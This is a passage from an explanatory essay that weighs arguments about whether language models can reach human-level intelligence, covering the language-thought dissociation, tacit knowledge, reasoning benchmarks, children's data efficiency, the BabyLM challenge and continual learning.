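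*The Larger Language Mistake* makes a related reply using the Nature paper that Riley relies on. Fedorenko and colleagues wrote that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought, and the essay argues that a reflection has to share some structure with what it reflects. It gives examples from the paper, such as how languages tend to keep related words close together. These examples give the argument little support, because keeping related words close makes a sentence easier to process but doesn't give the reader the reasoning behind the sentence.

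A better reason to think text contains reasoning is that people often write their reasoning down. Fedorenko and colleagues believe that language transformed our species by letting each generation pass its knowledge to the next. A geometry textbook contains the steps of a proof as well as the theorem, so that students can learn to write their own proofs. But the textbook was written for readers who could already reason to some extent, whereas a network starts with random weights.

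Experiments on networks are more informative about what language models can do than arguments about brains. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) reports that language models can recover the meaning of a text even when many of its words are replaced with nonsense. One model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". The structure of text evidently carries a lot of information about its meaning, although recovering a meaning isn't the same as reasoning about it.

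Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested whether a network could learn about something that its training data never directly described. They trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to make legal moves almost every time. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent one piece as the other colour, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board.

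This is a controlled perturbation, and it refutes the strongest version of the missing premise, that training on sequences of symbols can teach a machine only about the symbols. It doesn't show that a model can learn everything this way, because the moves of an Othello game completely determine the board, whereas a written description of a kitchen omits most of its details.

### Knowing how to ride a bicycle

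In a later post, quoted in *The Larger Language Mistake*, Riley replied to his critics that people have a lot of knowledge they can't put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle or play an instrument. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. If people never write it down, it won't be in a model's training text, no matter how much its developers collect.

*The Larger Language Mistake* replies that a sufficiently detailed description would let a reader infer what riding a bicycle involves. That is true, but the reader could learn a lot about balance and steering and still be unable to ride, so Riley is right about bicycles. His argument establishes a limit on general intelligence only if the missing knowledge matters for a wide range of work and a machine can't get it from another source. A robot could learn to ride by practising, as people do.

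Science provides a better example for Riley than bicycles do. In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne describe how gravitational-wave experts decided to ignore a paper from the fringes of their field, relying largely on tacit knowledge they had built up by talking to each other in a small, closed group. A model trained on every published paper in the field would have missed those conversations. Collins and Thorne say that language models "cannot or do not currently" have access to such talk. The difference between "cannot" and "do not" is important because, if the problem is only access, recordings of the conversations might solve much of it.

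Tacit knowledge can even count in favour of neural networks. Lowney (2026), in *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy*, notes that Polanyi thought tacit knowledge separated people from machines because machines follow explicit rules. Most computer programs in his day did, but nobody gives a language model rules for what makes a sentence sound natural. It learns this from examples and can't necessarily state what it has learned. Lowney therefore sees the success of neural networks as support for Polanyi's account of knowing.

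Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that these models can have tacit knowledge in a different sense, taken from the philosopher Martin Davies. Roughly, a system has it if a single internal state explains a whole pattern of related answers. A model could tacitly know grammar in this sense without knowing how to do anything physical, so Budding's conclusion doesn't refute Riley's point about bicycles. But it does mean "tacit knowledge" is too broad a term to mark the boundary between people and machines.

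### Formal and functional competence

Fedorenko and Ivanova had already drawn a narrower conclusion about AI from the same neuroscience. With Kyle Mahowald and others, they distinguished formal from functional competence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language. Functional competence is using the language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. Someone with formal competence knows that "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" needs "are" rather than "is". Working out whether the keys would still be there if somebody moved the table takes functional competence.

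Mahowald and colleagues judged that the language models of the time had mastered much of formal competence but were uneven at functional tasks. They warned against assuming that a system good at language must be good at thought, and against dismissing a model's grasp of language because it reasons badly.

This argument depends much less on evidence from the brain than Riley's does. The brain is evidence that the skills can exist separately, so researchers should test them separately, and the evidence for which skills the models have comes from tests of the models. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that better models would need separate mechanisms for language and thought, which engineers could build in or which might develop during training. They didn't conclude that machines of this kind can't reason. The failures they described were in earlier models, but the distinction is still useful.

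Another of their co-authors, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, takes a similar position in *Language Is Not All You Need*. He thinks intelligence involves far more than language and proposes combining language with programs that reason about probabilities. Even if he is right, language models could still be able to reason to some extent.

### Looking for separate units inside language models

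If separate mechanisms can develop during training, researchers should be able to find them. In *The LLM Language Network*, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used the method that neuroscientists use on people. They gave 18 language models sentences and lists of invented words, and picked out the units that responded more to the sentences. Switching off a small share of these units severely impaired the models' performance on language tests, while switching off the same number of random units did not. The selected units also matched recordings from the human language network better than random units did, though this match doesn't establish that the models and the brain share a mechanism.

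They then looked for units specialised for difficult reasoning and for thinking about other people's beliefs. They found such units in some models but not in others, though all the models had learned from text. This counts against the missing premise, because in at least some models, training on text seems to have produced units that specialise in reasoning. The brain's separation of language from thought is therefore no reason to think that text can teach only language.

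The evidence is still limited. A unit can respond more during a reasoning task without doing the reasoning. Damage to a model's language units will also lower its scores on reasoning tests, because the model has to read a question before it can answer it. The differences between models suggest that specialised reasoning units may not be necessary, or that this method often misses them.

*When Less Language is More* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models after removing the parts of their activity that identify which language they are working in, such as Chinese or Swahili. This generally improved reasoning across ten models and 11 languages. The models therefore seem to do some of their reasoning in a form that different languages share. This separation is narrower than the one in the brain, because the researchers removed what distinguishes one language from another, not the models' ability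 to use language.

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), AlKhamissi and other colleagues deliberately divided a language model into four modules, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, based on four brain networks. Removing a module mostly harmed the tasks it was meant for, and the full model did as well as comparable ordinary models, or better. A brain-like division is therefore possible and may be useful, but it isn't required, since ordinary models did nearly as well.

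### Mathematics problems and unfamiliar games

The most direct way to test whether these systems can reason is to give them problems that require it. In July 2025, a few months before Riley's essay, the best AI system could solve about 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI later corrected. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then solved the tier's last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best systems apart.

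The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because one was measured before the correction and the other after it, but the correction alone can't explain such a large rise. OpenAI also paid for much of the work on FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and answers. Epoch AI says OpenAI agreed not to train on them, but outsiders can't check.

ARC-AGI-3 is further from ordinary text. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

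The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for the model from the same day in September. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes each move to the game and manages the model's memory.

| Harness | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Treats models from every company alike | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context | 99.9% |

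The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models. The 99.9% score is a better guide to what the model can do with good supporting software, but part of that score is due to the software. Developers can also practise on the games that ARC Prize has made public, so the games in the test may be less unfamiliar than they seem. A system that could only imitate how people communicate would be unlikely to score this well with either harness.

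These results are strong evidence against the claim that systems of this kind can't reason. The systems may only imitate reasoning, but that wouldn't let us predict which problems they will fail to solve. The same is true of Ramaswamy's claim that artificial networks can't reason as a brain does.

The results are much weaker evidence against the claim that text alone isn't enough. Developers also train these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model therefore learns which of its own attempts worked, which it couldn't learn from existing text. OpenAI had released o1, a model trained this way to reason before answering, more than a year before Riley published his first premise, so the premise was already out of date in this respect. Many models also learn from images. Nobody has trained a system of GPT-6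 Astra's ability on text prediction alone, so Riley and LeCun could still be right about text.

Riley's essay ends with a separate argument that would apply even to a system as good as people at every ordinary mental task. Following the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Richard Rorty, he argues that great scientific advances begin when someone becomes dissatisfied with the existing way of describing the world. He says an AI system has no reason to be dissatisfied with its data, so it can only recombine what people already know. *The Larger Language Mistake* replies that Einstein also built on the work of others, including Mach, Lorentz and Poincaré, and that dissatisfaction with a theory comes from noticing where it fails.

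A machine could detect such a failure without feeling anything, for example by comparing a theory's predictions with measurements, so Riley's argument doesn't prove that AI can't make such advances. But high scores on FrontierMath don't refute the argument either, because mathematicians already knew the answer to every problem in the benchmark.

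## Children learn from less data and keep learning

While Riley's argument was about what language models learn from, two others are about how they learn. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the amount of text that developers use to train a language model, and people keep learning all their lives, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Critics have taken each difference as a sign that these models can't reach human-level ability.

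### Counting words and counting bytes

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. That is 26 to 91 million words by age 13, so 100 million is a generous round figure for early adolescence. At about three-quarters of a word per token, a language model's training set of 10 trillion tokens contains 7.5 trillion words, or 75,000 times as many. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the usual gap lower, at three or four orders of magnitude.

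The essay *AI Learning Efficiency* bases a necessity argument on this gap. A child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours every day would have heard only about 105 million by age four, an estimate the essay calls ludicrously high. It concludes that language models don't learn "the way a general intelligence would" and so probably won't become one.

Yann LeCun counts bytes instead, and includes what the child sees. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces one version of his calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and LeCun assumes that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second. By this count, the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through both eyes, roughly 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes in a training set of 10 trillion two-byte tokens.

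The assumption of 10 bytes a second matters a lot. Other estimates put the total traffic from the eyes at between 1 and 10 million bits a second, far less than this assumption implies. Estimates of the amount of text vary too. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, about LeCun's new company, gives his figure for all the text on the internet as 10¹⁴ bytes.

| Assumed signal from both eyes | Child's total by age four | Compared with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text | Compared with 10¹⁴ bytes of text |
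|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes a second per fibre | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 58 times as much | 12 times as much |
| 10 million bits a second in total | 7 × 10¹³ bytes | 3.6 times as much | 0.7 times as much |
| 1 million bits a second in total | 7 × 10¹² bytes | 0.4 times as much | 0.07 times as much |

So the child can have received far less data than the model or far more, depending on the unit and on a number that nobody has measured well. Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in many bytes and learns almost nothing from most of them. LeCun grants that video is redundant, but he thinks a system needs that redundancy to learn by prediction.

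He concludes that text carries too little information to teach a machine how the world works. One comment on the LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes the good objection that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people. Someone blind from birth receives almost none of the bytes in the table and still learns to talk and reason like anyone else, so human intelligence can't require a huge amount of visual data. The comment adds that a fair count would have to include the images that leading models now train on.

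Words seem to me the better unit for comparing how much data children and language models need to learn a language, though children also experience the world around them as they hear words. Children do learn from fewer words, and we still need to explain why.

### What a genome can specify

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) answers that most of what animals can do is innate. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs its own species' kind of burrow. Evolution favours innate abilities because an animal that needs a month of practice may die before it has learned enough. Learning is worth the delay when conditions change too quickly for evolution to keep up. For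 example, a fruit-eating animal might be born tending to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit grows.

An animal's inborn abilities have to reach it through its genome, which limits what form they can take. Zador compares the size of the genome with the size of a complete wiring diagram:

- The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides (the letters of DNA). There are four kinds, so each can store two bits, and the total is about 6 × 10⁹ bits, a little under a gigabyte.
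- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits.
- With 10¹⁴ connections, the diagram would take 37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The diagram is about 600,000 times too big for the genome. (Zador writes "at least six orders of magnitude", slightly more than his own numbers give, and *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023), a follow-up from his laboratory, says five to six.) By contrast, the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* make about 7,000 connections, which take roughly 60,000 bits to list, and its genome has ample room for them.

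A human genome can therefore hold only compact rules for wiring, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" or "repeat this circuit across the cortex". Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. Evolution could have given us a bigger genome, since the lungfish's is more than 40 times the size of ours. But Zador thinks the bottleneck may be useful, because a rule that has to work all over the brain is more likely to work in a new situation.

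The calculation is sound, and small changes to the inputs wouldn't affect the conclusion. But it gives only an upper limit of a gigabyte on how much people know at birth, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Someone who thinks people learn nearly everything could cite the same numbers, since most of the detail in an adult brain must come from somewhere other than the genes. The evidence for inborn ability comes from the mice and the colts, and Zador himself calls humans an outlier that spends more time learning than perhaps any other animal.

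Zador then turns from animals to machines. He argues that what people want from AI is so closely fitted to human abilities that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve it." The genome calculation doesn't show that a brain-like structure is necessary. In 2019 he could add that networks were nowhere near a four-year-old at language or reasoning, but that is no longer true. His other examples, building a nest, stalking prey and loading a dishwasher, have held up better, although companies have since released videos of robots loading dishwashers.

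### Does pretraining stand in for evolution?

If a newborn already has the benefit of evolution, it isn't fair to compare a child's 100 million words with everything a network reads from a random start. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, "crappy evolution", and Zador similarly suggests renaming supervised learning "supervised evolution". On this view, evolution is a slow outer loop that produces a good learner, and a lifetime is a fast inner loop in which that learner picks up particular things. Pretraining is the network's outer loop, and its lifetime begins when someone gives it a task.

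This is a reasonable reply to anyone who treats the word count as proof that networks learn badly, but it has several faults as an account of what pretraining does.

Evolution passes on less than a gigabyte of information through the genome, while pretraining passes on every weight. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Pretraining also teaches things evolution couldn't have, such as the capital of France and the rules of Python, so it covers much of what a person learns in a lifetime as well. And evolution selects on how many offspring an animal has, whereas pretraining corrects the network on every token.

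Comparing pretraining to evolution also means we can no longer put a number on the data gap between networks and children. Nobody knows how many words evolution is worth, so we can't say whether a pretrained network has had more or less help than a baby. The evolution anchor in Cotra's forecast has the same problem with computation. A better test is how quickly a network learns something new after pretraining, or how well it does when it can't be trained on trillions of words.

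### Training on 100 million words

The BabyLM challenge, held every year since 2023, sets that second test. Researchers train a language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and evaluate it on a shared set of tests. One of these, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

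*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the last completed round. The human-likeness scores measure, among other things, whether the same words are difficult for a model and for human readers, and whether the model learns words in the same order as children.

| Model trained on 100 million words | Language tasks | Human-likeness | Average |
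|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner (its best version on average) | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |
| Simple Diffusion, 2025 winner on language tasks | 58.4 | 12.6 | 35.5 |
| CLASS-IT, 2025 winner for human-likeness | 52.9 | 20.4 | 36.6 |
| GPT-2, an older design with no special changes | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |

No new entry in this track beat the previous year's winner. Entries in the smaller track made more progress. The two best averaged 42.3, compared with 37.4 for the best existing model, and came close to the top score with ten times the text. Changes to the architecture or the training objective helped most. Many teams tried curriculum learning, in which a model sees easy text first, as a child might, but it was not among the best approaches.

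The best small models did about as well on grammar as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so a network does not need trillions of words to learn which sentences are grammatical. The models were much weaker on other tasks. They did worse than people on a set of language-understanding tests, and scored below 60% on a test of basic world knowledge where guessing gets 50%. Models of this size were also far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation.

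The most important failure is that the models couldn't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the circuits for this appeared only after a network had seen between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. If networks need a lot of text before they can learn quickly, that supports the comparison with evolution and means the small models lack what makes the large ones useful.

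BabyLM gives models some advantages over children and some disadvantages. Less than a third of the standard text is speech to children, and the rest includes film subtitles and a simplified Wikipedia. Models may also train on the text up to about ten times. The organisers introduced that cap in 2025 because entries that used more computation had been winning, and because, as Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, children don't hear everything hundreds of times. But models get only the words, without the bodies, objects and faces that accompany them when a child hears speech.

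Adding images to the training data hasn't closed the gap. No entry in the track for text with images has beaten the organisers' own models, and entries that learned from a larger "teacher" model did no better than those trained only on text. The organisers have merged both kinds of entry into the main tracks. The image results are only weak evidence against LeCun's view that sight is what the machines are missing, because few teams tried using images and the image data they received may have limited them.

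The fourth round adds Dutch and Chinese, and its workshop is in late October 2026. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best grammar scores on its multilingual leaderboard on 6 May were 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. A separate contest for Chinese had finished by July. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that the overall winner's 93 million words included 6.76 million words of facts that its developers had added. Choosing text well is a legitimate way to use less of it, but parents don't select what their children hear on that scale.

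### One child's video

Vong and colleagues went further and used the experience of a single child, who wore a head-mounted camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video gave them 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, but covered only about 1% of the child's waking life over those months.

The network has one part that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more similar when the picture and the utterance occurred at the same moment, and less similar when they didn't. The network has no built-in rule that different words tend to have different meanings, nor any of the other inborn rules that some psychologists think children need.

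Vong and colleagues tested the network by giving it a word and four pictures. With frames from the same child's video, it picked the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a similar network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 66.7%. When they shuffled the training data so that words no longer matched what the child was seeing, the network's score fell to 26.7%, so it had learned from the pairing.

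Pictures of objects on a plain white background were much harder for the network, which scored 34.7% against 99.4% for CLIP. It got more than half the trials right for only 16 of 64 words. Some of its mistakes were childlike. For example, it confused "hand" with "sand" because the family mostly talked about hands when the child was playing in sand.

Brenden Lake, the senior author, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise in a meaningful way. The first result supports him, but the second shows that the other 400 million pictures helped. The network also had help that a baby doesn't get, because the words in its transcripts were already separated and it went over the same video many times. However, it learned from still frames, which makes verbs difficult. The study is good evidence that a general learning method can start learning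 words without special inborn rules, but weak evidence about how far that method would get with the other 99% of the child's day.

### Why networks forget

Children also learn continually from a stream of experience, which Vong and colleagues mention as one of the ways their network differs from a child. The obvious way to make a network do the same is to keep training it on new data, but for decades the problem has been that the network forgets what it learned earlier.

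A unit with a few weights can show why. Suppose its output should be 1 for birds that fly and 0 for birds that don't. It has one weight for "bird", which every bird shares, and one for each species. All start at 0. After training on robins, the "bird" and "robin" weights are each 0.5, so the output for a robin is 1. If the unit is then trained only on penguins, its output starts at 0.5, which is too high, so training lowers the "bird" and "penguin" weights by 0.25 each. The output for a penguin is now correct, but the output for a robin has dropped to 0.75. Training on ostriches lowers the robin output to 0.63, and training on emus lowers it to 0.56, even though none of this training included robins. If the training had mixed all four birds together, the weights would have settled at values that gave the correct output for each.

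James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly repeated the penguin example with a larger network in their 1995 paper *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. They proposed that the brain avoids the problem by learning at two speeds. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, stores particular events quickly. It then replays them among older memories, partly during sleep. The cortex learns slowly from this mixture.

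The theory has good support. Henry Molaison, whose surgeons removed most of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953, could no longer form lasting memories of events but kept many from long before the operation. In rats, cells that fire together as the animal explores tend to fire together again when it sleeps. In a controlled perturbation, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity that carry this replay, and the rats learned a maze more slowly. But the theory has had to change. Rats that already know a layout well can learn a new item in it from a single trial and soon no longer need the hippocampus to remember it, so the cortex doesn't always learn slowly. McClelland later showed that his networks could also learn new facts quickly when those facts fitted their earlier training.

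### Replay in an Atari program

In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the picture on the screen and the score. It stored its last million or so experiences and trained on random samples of them, a method called experience replay, so that each training step mixed old experiences with new ones. In Breakout, the program scored about 317 with replay and about 10 without it.

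Hassabis and his co-authors cite this as a case of neuroscience helping AI, and replay does serve a purpose in the program similar to the one the theory says it serves in the brain. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had used experience replay in 1992, three years before the complementary systems paper, mainly to get more learning out of each experience. DeepMind also trained a new network for every game, so the program didn't keep learning from one game to the next.

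DeepMind tried to remove that limit in 2017 with a method called elastic weight consolidation, which makes a weight harder to change the more it mattered to earlier tasks:

quantity to minimise = error on new task + λ × sum of (importance of weight × (change in weight)²)

The number λ sets how strongly the network protects old knowledge. With this protection, one network could learn several Atari games in turn, though not as well as separate networks did. But protecting old knowledge can also make new learning harder. In the bird example, a unit that protected "bird" completely would never forget the robin, but it would have to learn each flightless bird as a separate exception.

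### Models that stop learning when they ship

A user can correct a language model for an hour, but the next conversation starts with the same weights. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, Dwarkesh Patel called this the main thing holding the models back. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn the saxophone that way, however good the notes. He put the odds at about even that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does.

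Richard Sutton went further in an interview with Patel that September. He said that language models are a dead end because they don't learn from the results of their actions, and that an architecture able to learn continually would replace them. In the November interview, Sutskever said that people rely on continual learning instead of starting with all the knowledge they need. Patel claims that the lack of continual learning is a bottleneck, while Sutton comes much closer to arguing that continual learning is necessary. Sutton's argument needs the premise that a system can learn continually only by changing its weights.

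Researchers are still developing ways to change a model's weights after release. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write study notes on a passage and then train on them, and they rewarded it for notes that helped. It then answered 47% of questions about the passages correctly without seeing them again, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. But it still forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

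Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They taught a model new facts and then measured how much worse it had become at answering other questions. Ordinary training cut its score on those questions by 89%. When they updated only the few memory slots that the model used most for the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned just as much. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues report that a model can learn several skills in a row with little forgetting if it trains on answers it wrote itself while shown a good example.

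These results suggest that catastrophic forgetting is an engineering problem rather than an unavoidable limit. But they come from learning only a few facts or skills in sequence, while an employee learns thousands in their first year.

### Notes instead of new weights

The other reply is that the weights don't need to change. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested roughly this in an interview with Patel in February 2026, saying that what a model can take in within one context may be enough for most work. A context of a million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A system can also write notes to a file and read them back the next day.

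In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 gave an early example of a model learning from material in its context without any change to its weights. Kalamang is a language of Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. Given a grammar book, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences, the model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. A later study by Aycock and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the translated examples and hardly any from the grammatical explanations, so the model did not learn quite as a linguist would.

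The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a stronger case, because GPT-6 Astra worked out many of them as it played, with its weights fixed. This shows that a model can learn a new task without changing its weights, at least when the task takes hours rather than months.

Patel's saxophone example is still a fair objection for longer work. Notes hold only what somebody thought to write down, which leaves out much of the tacit knowledge that Riley and Collins and Thorne describe. Models also tend to use a long context less reliably than a short one, and they have to reread their notes every time. In practice, developers keep recent events in a context and a file of notes, and train a new model every few months. This looks a bit like the hippocampus and the cortex, except that what one user taught the old model usually doesn't reach the new one.

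### Scarce data and changing jobs

Both arguments start from undisputed facts about people, and both also need the premise that a machine has no other way to get the same result. That premise has repeatedly proved false where data is plentiful. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, needed some 40 million practice games, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime, and got them by playing itself. Language models needed trillions of words, and that much text was available. The amount of data needed can also be reduced. DeepMind's Atari program practised each game for the equivalent of 38 days. In 2021 EfficientZero, a program that learns partly from its own predictions of what would happen next, did about as well with 500 times less data. It beat the typical human score on a set of 26 games after two hours of play on each.

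The argument from data should be strongest where nobody can produce more data, such as for a language with no written examples, a disease with 50 known patients, or a household robot that breaks things while it practises. A system that learned as efficiently as a child would have a real advantage there, but the BabyLM results give little reason to think one exists yet.

The argument from continual learning should hold best for jobs that change or that depend on knowing particular people and projects for a long time. It is also the harder of the two to check. Most benchmarks have a model start each problem with no memory of the previous ones, so even a perfect score is poor evidence about whether the model would do a job better in its sixth month than in its first.
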